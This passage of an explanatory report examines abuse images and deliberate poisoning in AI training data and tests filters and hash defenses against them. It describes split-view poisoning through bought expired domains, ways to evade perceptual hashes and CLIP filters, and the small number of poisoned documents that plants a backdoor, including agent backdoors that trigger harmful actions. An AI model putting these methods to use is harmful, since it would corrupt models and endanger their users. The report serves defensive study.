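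The correction also contained an error. Pfefferkorn at first assumed Amazon's reports were matches with real abuse images, and Bloomberg's story described hundreds of thousands of items that Amazon believed to include child sexual abuse. Pfefferkorn soon added a note about the false positives, and in April Amazon found that only 4,376 of the year's reports were correct. Citing the original figures as evidence of how much abuse material is in training data overstates what Amazon confirmed by a factor of about 250.

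### What other developers disclose

No other large developer has published comparable numbers. The fullest collection of statements is in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's progress report on companies that had signed voluntary child-safety commitments. Thorn did not audit the companies' answers. Several of the companies also answered Bloomberg's questions in January 2026.

| Developer | What it says it does | What it says it found |
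|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching and child-safety classifiers at several stages | "A number of instances" in 2025, which it reported to NCMEC |
| OpenAI | Scans training data and removes CSAM | Potential CSAM, which it reported to NCMEC |
| Meta | Filters all data except from sources it considers already protected | No comment |
| Anthropic | Searches for CSAM; was still setting up hash matching in the period to spring 2025 | Has reported none from its training data |
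| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity with its own classifiers and excludes certain websites | No figures |

Meta does not filter a dataset if humans have fully reviewed it, or if it comes from a platform that appears to follow industry standards for detecting abuse images. If someone altered an image to get past such a platform's hash check, Meta would not run a second check.

Mistral takes nearly the opposite approach and deletes all nudity. This can remove abuse images that are on no hash list, without anyone at the company having to look at them. Portnoff and Simpson point out that the approach is limited because abuse material has features that other nude images may lack, and some exploitative images of children contain no nudity. Mistral chose not to disclose how well its classifiers perform.

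NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 12,000 reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material that companies said they had found in training data. That number is hard to reconcile with the "handful of reports" that NCMEC described to Bloomberg in January 2026. NCMEC does not explain the difference or say how many of the 12,000 reports it confirmed.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is not among the companies in Thorn's report. In August 2026, victims of child abuse filed a class action that accuses it of training Grok on real abuse images. As CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* (2026) describes the complaint, part of the argument is that X's terms make posts available for training, so abuse images on the platform probably ended up in the training data. That is an inference from the company's terms, and nobody has published a scan of the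 data. The court case could, however, force xAI to disclose how it filters them.

### Reporting is compulsory, searching is not

US federal law requires companies to report suspected abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. Using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, out of more than 2,000 that had registered to file reports.

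A developer that doesn't scan its training data therefore has nothing to report, while one that does takes on legal duties and, as Amazon found, gets bad publicity. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University told 404 Media in 2023 that companies "just don't want to know". Scanning has become more common since then. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that far more companies, including some of the largest, had asked for help cleaning datasets over the past year.

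The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* advised developers to check future datasets against lists of known material. The Canadian Centre goes further and calls for laws on how developers build AI systems. Until such laws exist, the public has to rely on most developers' own accounts of what their filters do.

### Deliberate smuggling

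None of these scans and disclosures documents a deliberate attempt to get abuse images into a training set. The investigators who explain how the images got there blame indiscriminate collection. 404 Media notes that such material circulates on the open web and mainstream platforms, where any large crawl will pick up some of it. The duplicates in LAION-5B are consistent with this explanation, since people who share abuse images repost the same ones for years.

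The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A hash match identifies a picture but not why someone put it online, so a developer would count a smuggled image caught by the filter as ordinary contamination. Images that got through would not be counted, so Amazon's total would be 4,376 however many altered images had passed its filter.

A second scan with a different method can find what the first one missed, as it did for LAION-5B and CommonPool. But even Thiel's audit was poorly suited to finding images altered to defeat PhotoDNA. Nearest-neighbour search might have turned up such an image, but the team then submitted the neighbours to PhotoDNA, which would probably not have matched it. Thorn's classifier offered the only other chance of finding it, and the team sent just the highest-scoring results from that classifier to the Canadian Centre.

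## Poisoning experiments and what the filters can stop

The scans looked for pictures that are illegal in themselves, but poisoned images can have harmless content. For example, an adversary who wants an image generator to put a certain company's logo on the chairs it draws could add ordinary photographs of chairs with a small logo on them to the training data. Even a perfect safety classifier would pass them.

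Poisoned items harm the model through their combined effect, which a filter that scores each item separately does not measure. A filter's recall on unsafe pictures therefore can't be used to estimate how much poison it removes.

### Pictures that change after the check

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so. They studied datasets that consist of links. Split-view poisoning is possible in these datasets because website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and whoever registers a name next controls what the old image links return.

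Researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer datasets. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.09% to 6.48%.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 320,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 6.7 million |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 2.9 million |
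| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 11 million |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 3,900 |

Not every expired domain name is for sale, but Carlini and colleagues calculated that less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

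This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, the researchers registered a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They counted a download only if one IP address had requested at least 90% of the links they controlled in a dataset, so the figure leaves out people who fetched smaller parts.

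No check at indexing time can stop an attacker from swapping an image later, because the safety and caption scores in an index describe the picture the website served on the day of the check. Only a check on the downloaded copy, such as a hash comparison or a second run of the filters, examines the data the model will train on.

A changed image is not suspicious in itself. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M differed from the originals, under a strict test that also counts many harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that looked malicious. In a smaller dataset, one domain had both a new owner and new images, but the owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

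### Exposure since then

The 2022 survey seems to be the latest count of expired domains across whole datasets. Later sources show only that the conditions for the attack persist. Carlini and colleagues added three datasets released after the first version of their study, and none came with cryptographic hashes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that CommonPool, which its developers intended as a successor to LAION-5B, is also a list of links rather than images.

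People still download such lists years after their release. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a team processing 941 million links from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool. By 3 April 2026, about three years after DataComp's release, the team had processed 372 million and was still going. Any of the links could have changed during those three years.

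Expired domains also have a busy market. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026. One group had spent an estimated $7 million or more on old names. These buyers want an old name's visitors and reputation, and nothing suggests they are interested in training data. But as the speculator's advertisements show, a buyer can put the wrong picture into a dataset without meaning to.

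*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation, where users uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of future image generators. The protesters acted openly, and a developer could easily recognise their images. According to the same work, targeted attacks on LAION's data are fairly easy because so many links have died.

### What 1,000 images did to CLIP

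Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning by training a new CLIP model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The original images were all hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who controls a website cannot edit the captions in the dataset's index.

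In the poisoning experiments, attempts to make the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category succeeded 60% of the time. Attempts to make the Stable Diffusion safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The second result matters for filtering because many embedding filters depend on CLIP. A developer who trains a new CLIP on unchecked web data and then filters with it may be using a compromised filter. In the experiment, however, each attack changed the model's treatment of only one chosen image.

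The researchers also put the poisoned images straight into the training set, so their success rates don't show how much of the poison a filter would have removed.

### Poison with a good caption score

A caption check does little against poisoned images that still match their captions. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) added logos to the images in two public collections used to fine-tune image generators, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They wanted the model to add the logo to its own pictures even when no one asked for it.

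The alteration changed the similarity between picture and caption by an average of 0.008. LAION's cut-off for English captions was 0.28, so the change would matter only for pairs very close to that line. The researchers conclude that filters based on CLIP scores would be easy to get past, but they infer this from the scores rather than from running a full pipeline.

Human and AI reviewers did no better. Study participants shown 25 altered and 25 original images rejected few of the altered ones. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rejected slightly more, but it rejected originals at a similar rate.

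The attack is much less alarming given how many images it has to alter. Altering a quarter of the first collection put the logo in 10.5% of the model's pictures, and altering the whole collection put it in 45%. When the attacker tied the logo to a word such as "backpack", altering 5% of the images put it in 48.5% of pictures, but altering 1% put it in only 8.5%. One per cent of LAION-5B is more than 58 million images. These results come from fine-tuning, so the percentages may differ for a model trained from scratch, but the realistic victim is someone who downloads a small ready-made dataset from a stranger.

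Jang and colleagues also found a weakness in the attack. GPT-4o could pick out the repeated logo when they showed it several images at once and asked about the set. They consider this check too expensive for large datasets and leave a cheaper version to later work.

### Nineteen attacks and four filters

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran filters on the poison from 19 published attacks. Eight of the attacks target models like CLIP that learn from image–caption pairs. Nine target the fine-tuning of vision-language models, and two test whether poisoned images affect a model that reuses a poisoned encoder. The researchers' own filter, also called TraceGuard, looks for patterns that recur across a dataset, such as a phrase that appears with otherwise unrelated pictures.

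| Filter | What it examines | Poison removed (average) | Range across attacks | Clean data removed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Fit between picture and text | 36.5% | 0–100% | 4.6% |
| VDC | The same, judged by a vision-language model | 46.9% | 0–99.2% | 23.0% |
| Detect-CLIP | How typical an item is among similar ones | 7.4% | 0–50% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across the whole dataset | 98.4% | 90–100% | 5.4% |

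Filtering by CLIP score removed more than 90% of the poison in six attacks and less than 10% in ten, so its average describes hardly any individual attack. Deleting 5% of a dataset at random would also remove about 5% of the poison, so the filter was nearly useless against those ten. Its average was higher, at 66%, on the eight attacks closest to web-scale training.

LAION's cut-off was much stricter than the one in this test, since it discarded almost nine in ten candidate pairs. A stricter cut-off will catch more poisoned pairs whose captions don't fit their images. But where poisoned and clean pairs have the same scores, it will remove both at the same rate, so the share of poison in the dataset won't change.

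Training on data filtered by TraceGuard reduced the attack's success to 1% or less in 13 of the 19 cases, but several of the team's further tests make it doubtful that this would carry over to a web crawl. In one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four of the rates they tried below 5%. The poison rate in the CLIP experiment by Carlini and colleagues was 20,000 times lower than 5%. An attacker who knew how TraceGuard works could also cut its removal rate to 13% in one case and 1% in another, although the attack became much weaker in the second case. The filter also discarded 5% to 20% of datasets that contained no poison.

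*BadCLIP++* (2026), which describes one of the 19 attacks, also tested three filters and reports that some did not consistently detect this type of poison. Its claim that its own poisoned samples are indistinguishable from clean data is too strong, since TraceGuard removed all of them in Li and colleagues' main test. VDC removed 90%, but also discarded 31% of the clean data. However, this was also the attack whose poison TraceGuard missed at low poisoning rates, so the claim may be nearly true for the amounts of poison that would be realistic on the web.

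### Text in a real pipeline

The most complete test of a curation pipeline, and of duplicate removal in particular, used text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted poisoned passages into stored copies of crawled web pages, without changing any live websites, and ran them through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for language models.

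They estimated that outsiders could add text to 3.4% of the crawled pages. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the additions, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset is the product of these numbers:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Removing duplicates did not change the result. The program compared whole documents, and two pages that contain the same added passage usually differ in everything else.

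The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them and 92.8% of comparable pages that carried ordinary comments and no poison. They were rejecting low-quality pages, and the poison made little difference, so the 94.5% rate is not evidence of a strong defense against poisoning.

### How many items must survive

Whether a removal rate of 94.5% is good enough depends on how much poison an attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to express the amount as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer because an attacker would need more poison to reach the same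 share.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the intended behaviour was to respond with gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a separate experiment, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

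This makes it possible to say how good a filter has to be. If an attacker submits *n* items and the filter removes a share *r* of them, *n*(1 − *r*) survive. Keeping the survivors below 250 requires

*r* > 1 − 250/*n*

The filter must remove more than 75% of 1,000 items, or more than 97.5% of 10,000. Even that may not be enough, because the experiments show that 100 documents are too few for the attack to work and 250 are sufficient, so the real threshold is somewhere in between. The table therefore also gives a cautious target, and its last column shows how many items would survive a filter that matched TraceGuard's average.

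| Items submitted | Removal needed to leave fewer than 250 | Removal needed to leave no more than 100 | Survivors at 98.4% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% | 90% | 16 |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | 99% | 160 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | 99.9% | 1,600 |

In this model, if a filter removes a fraction *r* of poisoned items, the attacker must submit 1/(1 − *r*) times as many. At a 98.4% removal rate, that is 62.5 times as many, which would stop someone who can place only a few hundred items but not someone who can automate the process. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The researchers consider targeting 100,000 to 1 million pages feasible.

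The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but *r* probably isn't fixed for a public filter, because an attacker can test items against the filter in private, as with a public hash function.

An attack can succeed even if only a small share of its poison gets past the filter. Against one of the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues removed only the poison that the filter had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they removed all the poison.

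### How far the number 250 carries

The figure of 250 comes from a simple backdoor that makes text models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach. It may not hold for images or for other goals, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. They did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

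For images, the CLIP experiment suggests that the number of poisoned images needed may grow more slowly than the dataset, because 1,000 were enough in a dataset more than 100 times larger than those in earlier attacks of this kind. But Carlini and colleagues report this for only one dataset and one quantity of poison, so the result cannot show whether the number is constant. If roughly 1,000 images are needed, a filter would have to remove about 97.6% of the 41,000 images that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M. This overstates the danger somewhat, because the attacker cannot change the captions and many of those images would be useless for a given aim.

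The follow-up studies from 2026 disagree about how long the effect lasts. Graf and colleagues poisoned small language models so that they favoured one company over a competitor. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, poison amounting to 0.001% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Only 2.3 percentage points of that increase remained after ordinary instruction training, and larger models generally kept less of the effect.

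*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, reports backdoors that survived three stages of later training on clean data and were more effective in larger models. These backdoors make an AI agent take a harmful action when it meets a trigger. Both findings may be right. Instruction training gives a model many examples of how to compare things fairly, but if the trigger never appears in the clean data, the model doesn't learn to ignore it.

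The agent backdoors used poison amounting to 0.1% of the training text, about 600 times the share that 250 documents represent for Souly and colleagues' largest model. An attacker would find it harder to place that much poison. The agent-backdoor paper nevertheless concludes that filters would need near-perfect recall and that monitoring the finished agent's behavior is a more practical defense.

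### Unsafe images follow a different rule

A backdoor depends on the number of poisoned items in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues found that the influence of ordinary unsafe pictures on an image generator depends instead on their proportion. They trained the same model on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, then had each trained model generate 10,000 pictures, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

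| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 0 | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% |

When the training data included the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe with a dataset of 7.9 million images and 26.2% with a dataset of 1 million. The two datasets with an unsafe share of 1.2% gave similar results, although one had eight times as many unsafe images. A dataset of only 100,000 images did somewhat worse than expected from its unsafe share, probably because it lacked variety.

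The difference from backdoors makes sense because clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. Adding safe pictures does weaken the influence of unsafe ones, since both kinds affect what the model learns to draw.

A filter can therefore miss some unsafe images and still be useful, but it may achieve nothing if it misses a few hundred poisoned items. High recall still matters for unsafe images, though its effect is less abrupt than for poisoned items. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5%, or by about half, lowered unsafe outputs by less than 1 percentage point. Reducing it to 1.2% lowered them by nearly 6 points, and removing the rest lowered them by another 4.

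All of this effect appeared under the hostile prompts. With harmless ones, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data contained.

Filtering also could not eliminate unsafe outputs. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only the images that all four of their classifiers considered safe, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. With 1.5 million real web photographs that one classifier had passed, the figure was 23.1%. They suspect that the model can assemble unsafe images from parts learned from safe ones. Further training on a small, entirely safe collection raised the cleanest model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it made the model more capable in general.

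These results do not show how child abuse images affect a model, since the training data deliberately excluded them. The lowest nonzero share of unsafe images tested was 0.6%, roughly 16,000 times the share of links that LAION removed as suspected abuse material. At a share as small as LAION's, ordinary unsafe images would probably have no measurable effect on the model's output, but the experiments did not test a share close to that.

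## Which defenses have been tested and how they held up

Most defenses do well in the papers that introduce them, because their designers had particular attacks in mind. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns how a defense works and designs an attack around it, are a harder test. For example, TraceGuard, the poison filter described earlier, removed nearly all the poison from published attacks, but very little in two tests where the attacker knew how it worked.

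A defense has therefore survived testing only if informed attackers tried to break it and mostly failed. The table grades the main defenses by how they were tested, not by how well they did.

| Defense | Who attacked it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder retrained to resist alterations | Its developers, who knew the encoder but not the rest of the detector | Informed attackers, in part |
| Hash with a mathematical certificate (CertPHash) | Its developers and a rival team | Informed attackers |
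| Hash trained on altered pictures (DINOHash) | A rival team | Informed attackers |
| Repeated noisy matching of specially prepared pictures (DualShield) | Its developers | Informed attackers |
| PDQ with its information spread more evenly (RD-PHash) | Its developers | Informed attackers |
| Cryptographic hash check at download | Cryptographers, over many years | Informed attackers |
| Training method that sets suspicious pairs aside (SafeCLIP) | Its developers, with established kinds of poison | Older attacks |
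| Trusting a picture and caption only if many websites carry the pair | Nobody | Proposed |

### Retraining CLIP to resist alterations

An ordinary encoder can give very different embeddings to two pictures that look the same. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces this weakness by further training the encoder on altered pictures. Croce and colleagues used a version called FARE, which needs no captions or labels.

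For each training picture *x*, FARE looks for the small alteration *δ* that moves the embedding furthest. It then adjusts the new encoder *f* so that the altered picture lands close to where the original encoder *f*₀ had placed the unaltered one. In symbols, training chooses *f* to minimise the average over all pictures of

max |*f*₀(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *δ*)|², taken over every *δ* that changes no pixel value by more than *ε*.

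The chair photograph from the earlier example had the embedding (2, 1, 2). Suppose the worst alteration moves it to (−1, 2, 1), a squared distance of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. If training brings the altered picture's embedding back to (2, 1, 1.5), the squared distance falls to 0.25. Because training always targets the old embedding, the new encoder can replace CLIP in systems that already use it.

Croce and colleagues turned the robust encoder into a detector that gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a small labelled reference set. The attackers knew the encoder but not the reference pictures. The team also tried rejecting any picture flagged by either the robust detector or LAION's classifier.

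| Detector | Safe pictures kept | Unsafe pictures caught | Safe pictures kept under attack | Unsafe pictures caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP with reference pictures | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP with reference pictures | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| Robust CLIP plus LAION's classifier | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

LAION's classifier alone caught 28.2% of the altered unsafe pictures, so both robust versions are a large improvement. The 91.0% is a conservative estimate for this kind of attacker, because the team attacked the two detectors separately and counted a picture as missed if both attacks succeeded. A real attacker would need a single alteration that fooled both detectors.

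An attacker who also knows the head of LAION's classifier evades that classifier every time. Against that attacker, the combination reliably catches only what its robust half catches.

The price is more false positives. The combination rejected 10.4% of unaltered safe pictures, which would be about 610 million in a collection the size of LAION-5B. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B removed 176 million. (The detectors' separate error rates, 1.8% and 7.8%, add up to only 9.6%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

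When attackers tried to make safe pictures look unsafe, the combination kept only 9.3% of them, though this affects only the attackers' own copies.

A weak attack can make a defense look strong, so the team checked its attack methods. Running the attack longer barely changed the results, and a different, black-box attack did no better. The team ran these checks itself, and it ran them on a related test of image similarity rather than on the detector.

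In another check, robustness fell to zero when the attack could make large enough changes. The detector results cover only changes too small to notice, although these were twice as large as the ones the encoder had trained on. The 82.8% and 91.0% figures are probably too optimistic for an attacker who accepts visible damage.

Collecting the reference images is another obstacle. Croce and colleagues kept their collection small because downloading large numbers of pornographic images to their servers was a problem, and they expect a larger one to work better. Only organisations that may lawfully hold abuse images could build a collection of them.

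### What a certificate guarantees

The robust encoder's results depend on which attacks the team tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated range can change a filter's decision, whatever method the attacker uses.

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first perceptual hashes with such proofs. The team trained neural networks to imitate existing functions such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, and penalised a network if small changes to a picture could alter its hash too much or if different pictures could get hashes that were too similar.

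The proof works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose one number in a hash equals half of one pixel value plus a quarter of another. With pixel values of 100 and 40, the result is 60. If each pixel can change by up to 8, the result must lie between 54 and 66. A program called a verifier calculates such ranges through every layer of the network to find how far the complete hash could move. If the largest possible distance is within the match threshold, no alteration in the range can evade the filter.

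Yang and colleagues tested the PhotoDNA version on 10,000 everyday photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They certified every photograph against any change of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. For a network that had simply been trained on altered pictures, the verifier could certify only 0.01% of the photographs. The proof failed for the other 99.99%, but that doesn't mean attackers could use them to evade the network.

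The guarantee covers only slight changes to each pixel, up to 8 steps, and excludes edits such as cropping that move pixels around. When larger changes were allowed, a white-box attack evaded the certified network with 1.0% of pictures, compared with 89.2% for an unprotected network. Forced collisions still succeeded 18.7% of the time.

Proofs against collisions are much harder to obtain. The team obtained them only for a small network that hashes handwritten digits, certifying about 95% of the images. The verifier could not handle collision proofs for larger networks, so nobody has a comparable guarantee for photographs.

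### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Yang and colleagues report that their network, CertPHash, recognises ordinary edited copies better than the functions it imitates. Their score is 1 if every edited copy is closer to its original than any unrelated picture is, and about 0.5 if the hashes are no better than chance. Over 16 kinds of edits, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93 and PDQ 0.92.

The 0.98 figure is for a network trained to withstand changes of 1 step. A different network has the full certificate at 8 steps, where the verifier could certify only 79.5% of pictures for the less protected one. On a mixture of pornographic pictures and celebrity portraits, the two levels of protection scored 0.914 and 0.911, so the stronger guarantee appeared to make almost no difference to the score.

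However, this kind of score is poorly suited to web-scale matching. It measures whether copies tend to rank above unrelated pictures, but a filter also needs a fixed threshold that almost no unrelated pair will meet. In the earlier example of a web-scale scan, even one false match per billion comparisons would produce 5 million false matches.

*Double Down on Defense* tested the certified hashes at a fixed threshold, counting two hashes as a match if at most 20% of their bits differed. Among 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs, the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% and the PDQ version matched all of them. Even at 5.9%, an ordinary picture would match about 59,000 entries on a list of a million.

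A likely reason for the PDQ result appears in work by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*. They measured how evenly the hash bits vary across 1,000 photographs, using entropy. If a bit is 1 with probability *p*, its entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A hash bit's entropy ranges from 0, if the bit is the same for every picture, to 1, if it is 1 for half of them. PDQ's bits had an average entropy of 1.00, while those of its certified imitation averaged 0.50 or 0.43, depending on how strongly it was protected.

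If every bit had an entropy of 0.43, each would take its more common value in about 91% of pictures. Two unrelated hashes would then differ in about 41 of 256 bits, instead of 128. A threshold of 20% allows 51 differing bits, so most unrelated pairs would match. Yang and colleagues' threshold for PDQ, 90 bits, is even looser.

The hash that was certified against evasion could hardly tell pictures apart. The collisions are easy to check, and the entropy figures explain them well. But the two critical papers share several authors and both promote a rival defense, so they are not independent confirmation.

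Certification also came with lower detection rates when Croce and colleagues tested LipSim, an image-similarity measure with its own certificate. Its best version caught 65.8% of unaltered pornographic pictures and 26.2% of altered ones, while robust CLIP caught 92.2% and 75.0%. This test included a third category for suggestive pictures, so its figures differ from those in the table of detectors.

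### Hardened hashes under informed attack

*Double Down on Defense* also attacked eight neural hashes with white-box access, using 300 image pairs for each. The two CertPHash versions failed in 94.2% and 94.7% of cases. The alterations were far larger than the certificates cover, and the strongest clearly reduced image quality. The failures therefore do not contradict the certificates, but they show that little protection may remain outside the certified range.

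The other hashes failed every time, including the one from *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025), which was trained on altered pictures and presented as resistant to attack.

The paper's own defense, DualShield, combines two measures. One is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to both pictures, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. An alteration that barely crosses the threshold in one comparison is less likely to cross it in most of the noisy ones. The other measure changes each original picture slightly before publication, so that later copies are harder to push across the threshold.

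| Hash | Evasion without DualShield | Evasion with DualShield | Ordinary edited copies missed without it | Ordinary edited copies missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Across all eight hashes, the defense cut the average evasion rate from 98.6% to 11.8%, even though the attackers knew how it worked. The rate under the defense depended strongly on the size of the alterations, rising from 0.09% at the lowest of three strengths to 30.8% at the highest. The defense also made ordinary errors more common for some hashes. SSCD, a copy detector, went from missing one edited copy in 200 to nearly one in four.

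Smoothing also provides a certificate. If a share *p* of the noisy comparisons agree, no alteration smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the majority decision. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The team used a *σ* of 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons. If all 5,000 agree, one can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9986, which gives an *R* of about 0.30.

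Seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average certified radius, and the eighth is just below it. The figure is therefore the maximum that the noise and the number of comparisons allow, and is not evidence that the hashes are equally robust.

The range is also very small. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture contains 786,432 values, and a distance of 0.30 allows a change of one step out of 255 in about 5,800 of them, less than 1%. Almost all of DualShield's practical benefit is against changes too large for its proof to cover.

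The larger problem is that DualShield requires images to be prepared before publication. Photographers and agencies can do this with their own pictures, but nobody can do it for abuse images already in circulation. Smoothing alone doesn't need that preparation, but it left the evasion rate at 43.8%.

Even smoothing is awkward to use with hash lists. It adds noise to the listed picture, which requires the picture itself or a large stock of noisy hashes made from it, but developers receive only one hash per picture. They would also have to hash every web image many times, since the team used 100 noisy comparisons to reach a decision and another 5,000 to certify it.

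Jiang and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive repair for functions like PDQ. Most of PDQ's bits depend on faint features of a picture, which makes them easy to flip. Their method mixes strong and faint features so that all the bits are about equally hard to change. It reduced the number of bits attackers could flip by up to 71%, including for attackers who knew the mixing rule, and kept the entropy at 1.00. The team reports flipped bits rather than missed matches, so the result does not give an evasion rate at PDQ's recommended threshold.

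*Toward a Generalizable Perceptual Hashing Framework for Image Manipulation Detection* (Samanta, 2025) uses a function called SmartHash to find tampering, but SmartHash has fared no better against evasion. A 2026 test used the same 500 pictures against six hashing configurations, two of which were versions of SmartHash. An attacker with white-box access or a substitute model evaded all six with every picture at operational thresholds. Near-collisions succeeded less often against SmartHash than against some of the others, but only under the methods used in that test.

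Existing hash lists would not work with any of these replacements, so child-protection bodies would have to rehash their original pictures. CertPHash might have avoided this by imitating PDQ, but because of the difference in entropy, its hashes are not close enough to PDQ's to work with existing lists.

### Checking files at download

The simplest defense, which also offers the strongest guarantee, is to discard any downloaded file whose cryptographic hash differs from the one in the index. Knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker, because no one knows how to make a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, the usual hash function.

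Checking each downloaded image against a hash stored in the index prevents split-view poisoning, provided the index is trustworthy and its author hashed the image before anyone swapped it. The US National Security Agency recommends the same technique for AI data in general and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), advises organisations to quarantine or discard files that have changed.

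A hash check cannot detect content that was already bad when the index was built. An abuse image or poisoned picture that was online then will pass the check as long as the file has not changed. The agency also advises requiring dataset providers to certify that their data is free from compromise, but the provider of a web crawl could certify only that it had run its filters.

A hash check also works only if people use it. LAION and the maintainers of two Google caption datasets added SHA-256 hashes after researchers warned them about expired domains. The most popular download tool, which accounted for 75% of requests in that research, added an option to verify the hashes, but it is off by default. Two older face datasets included hashes from the start, but for each, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

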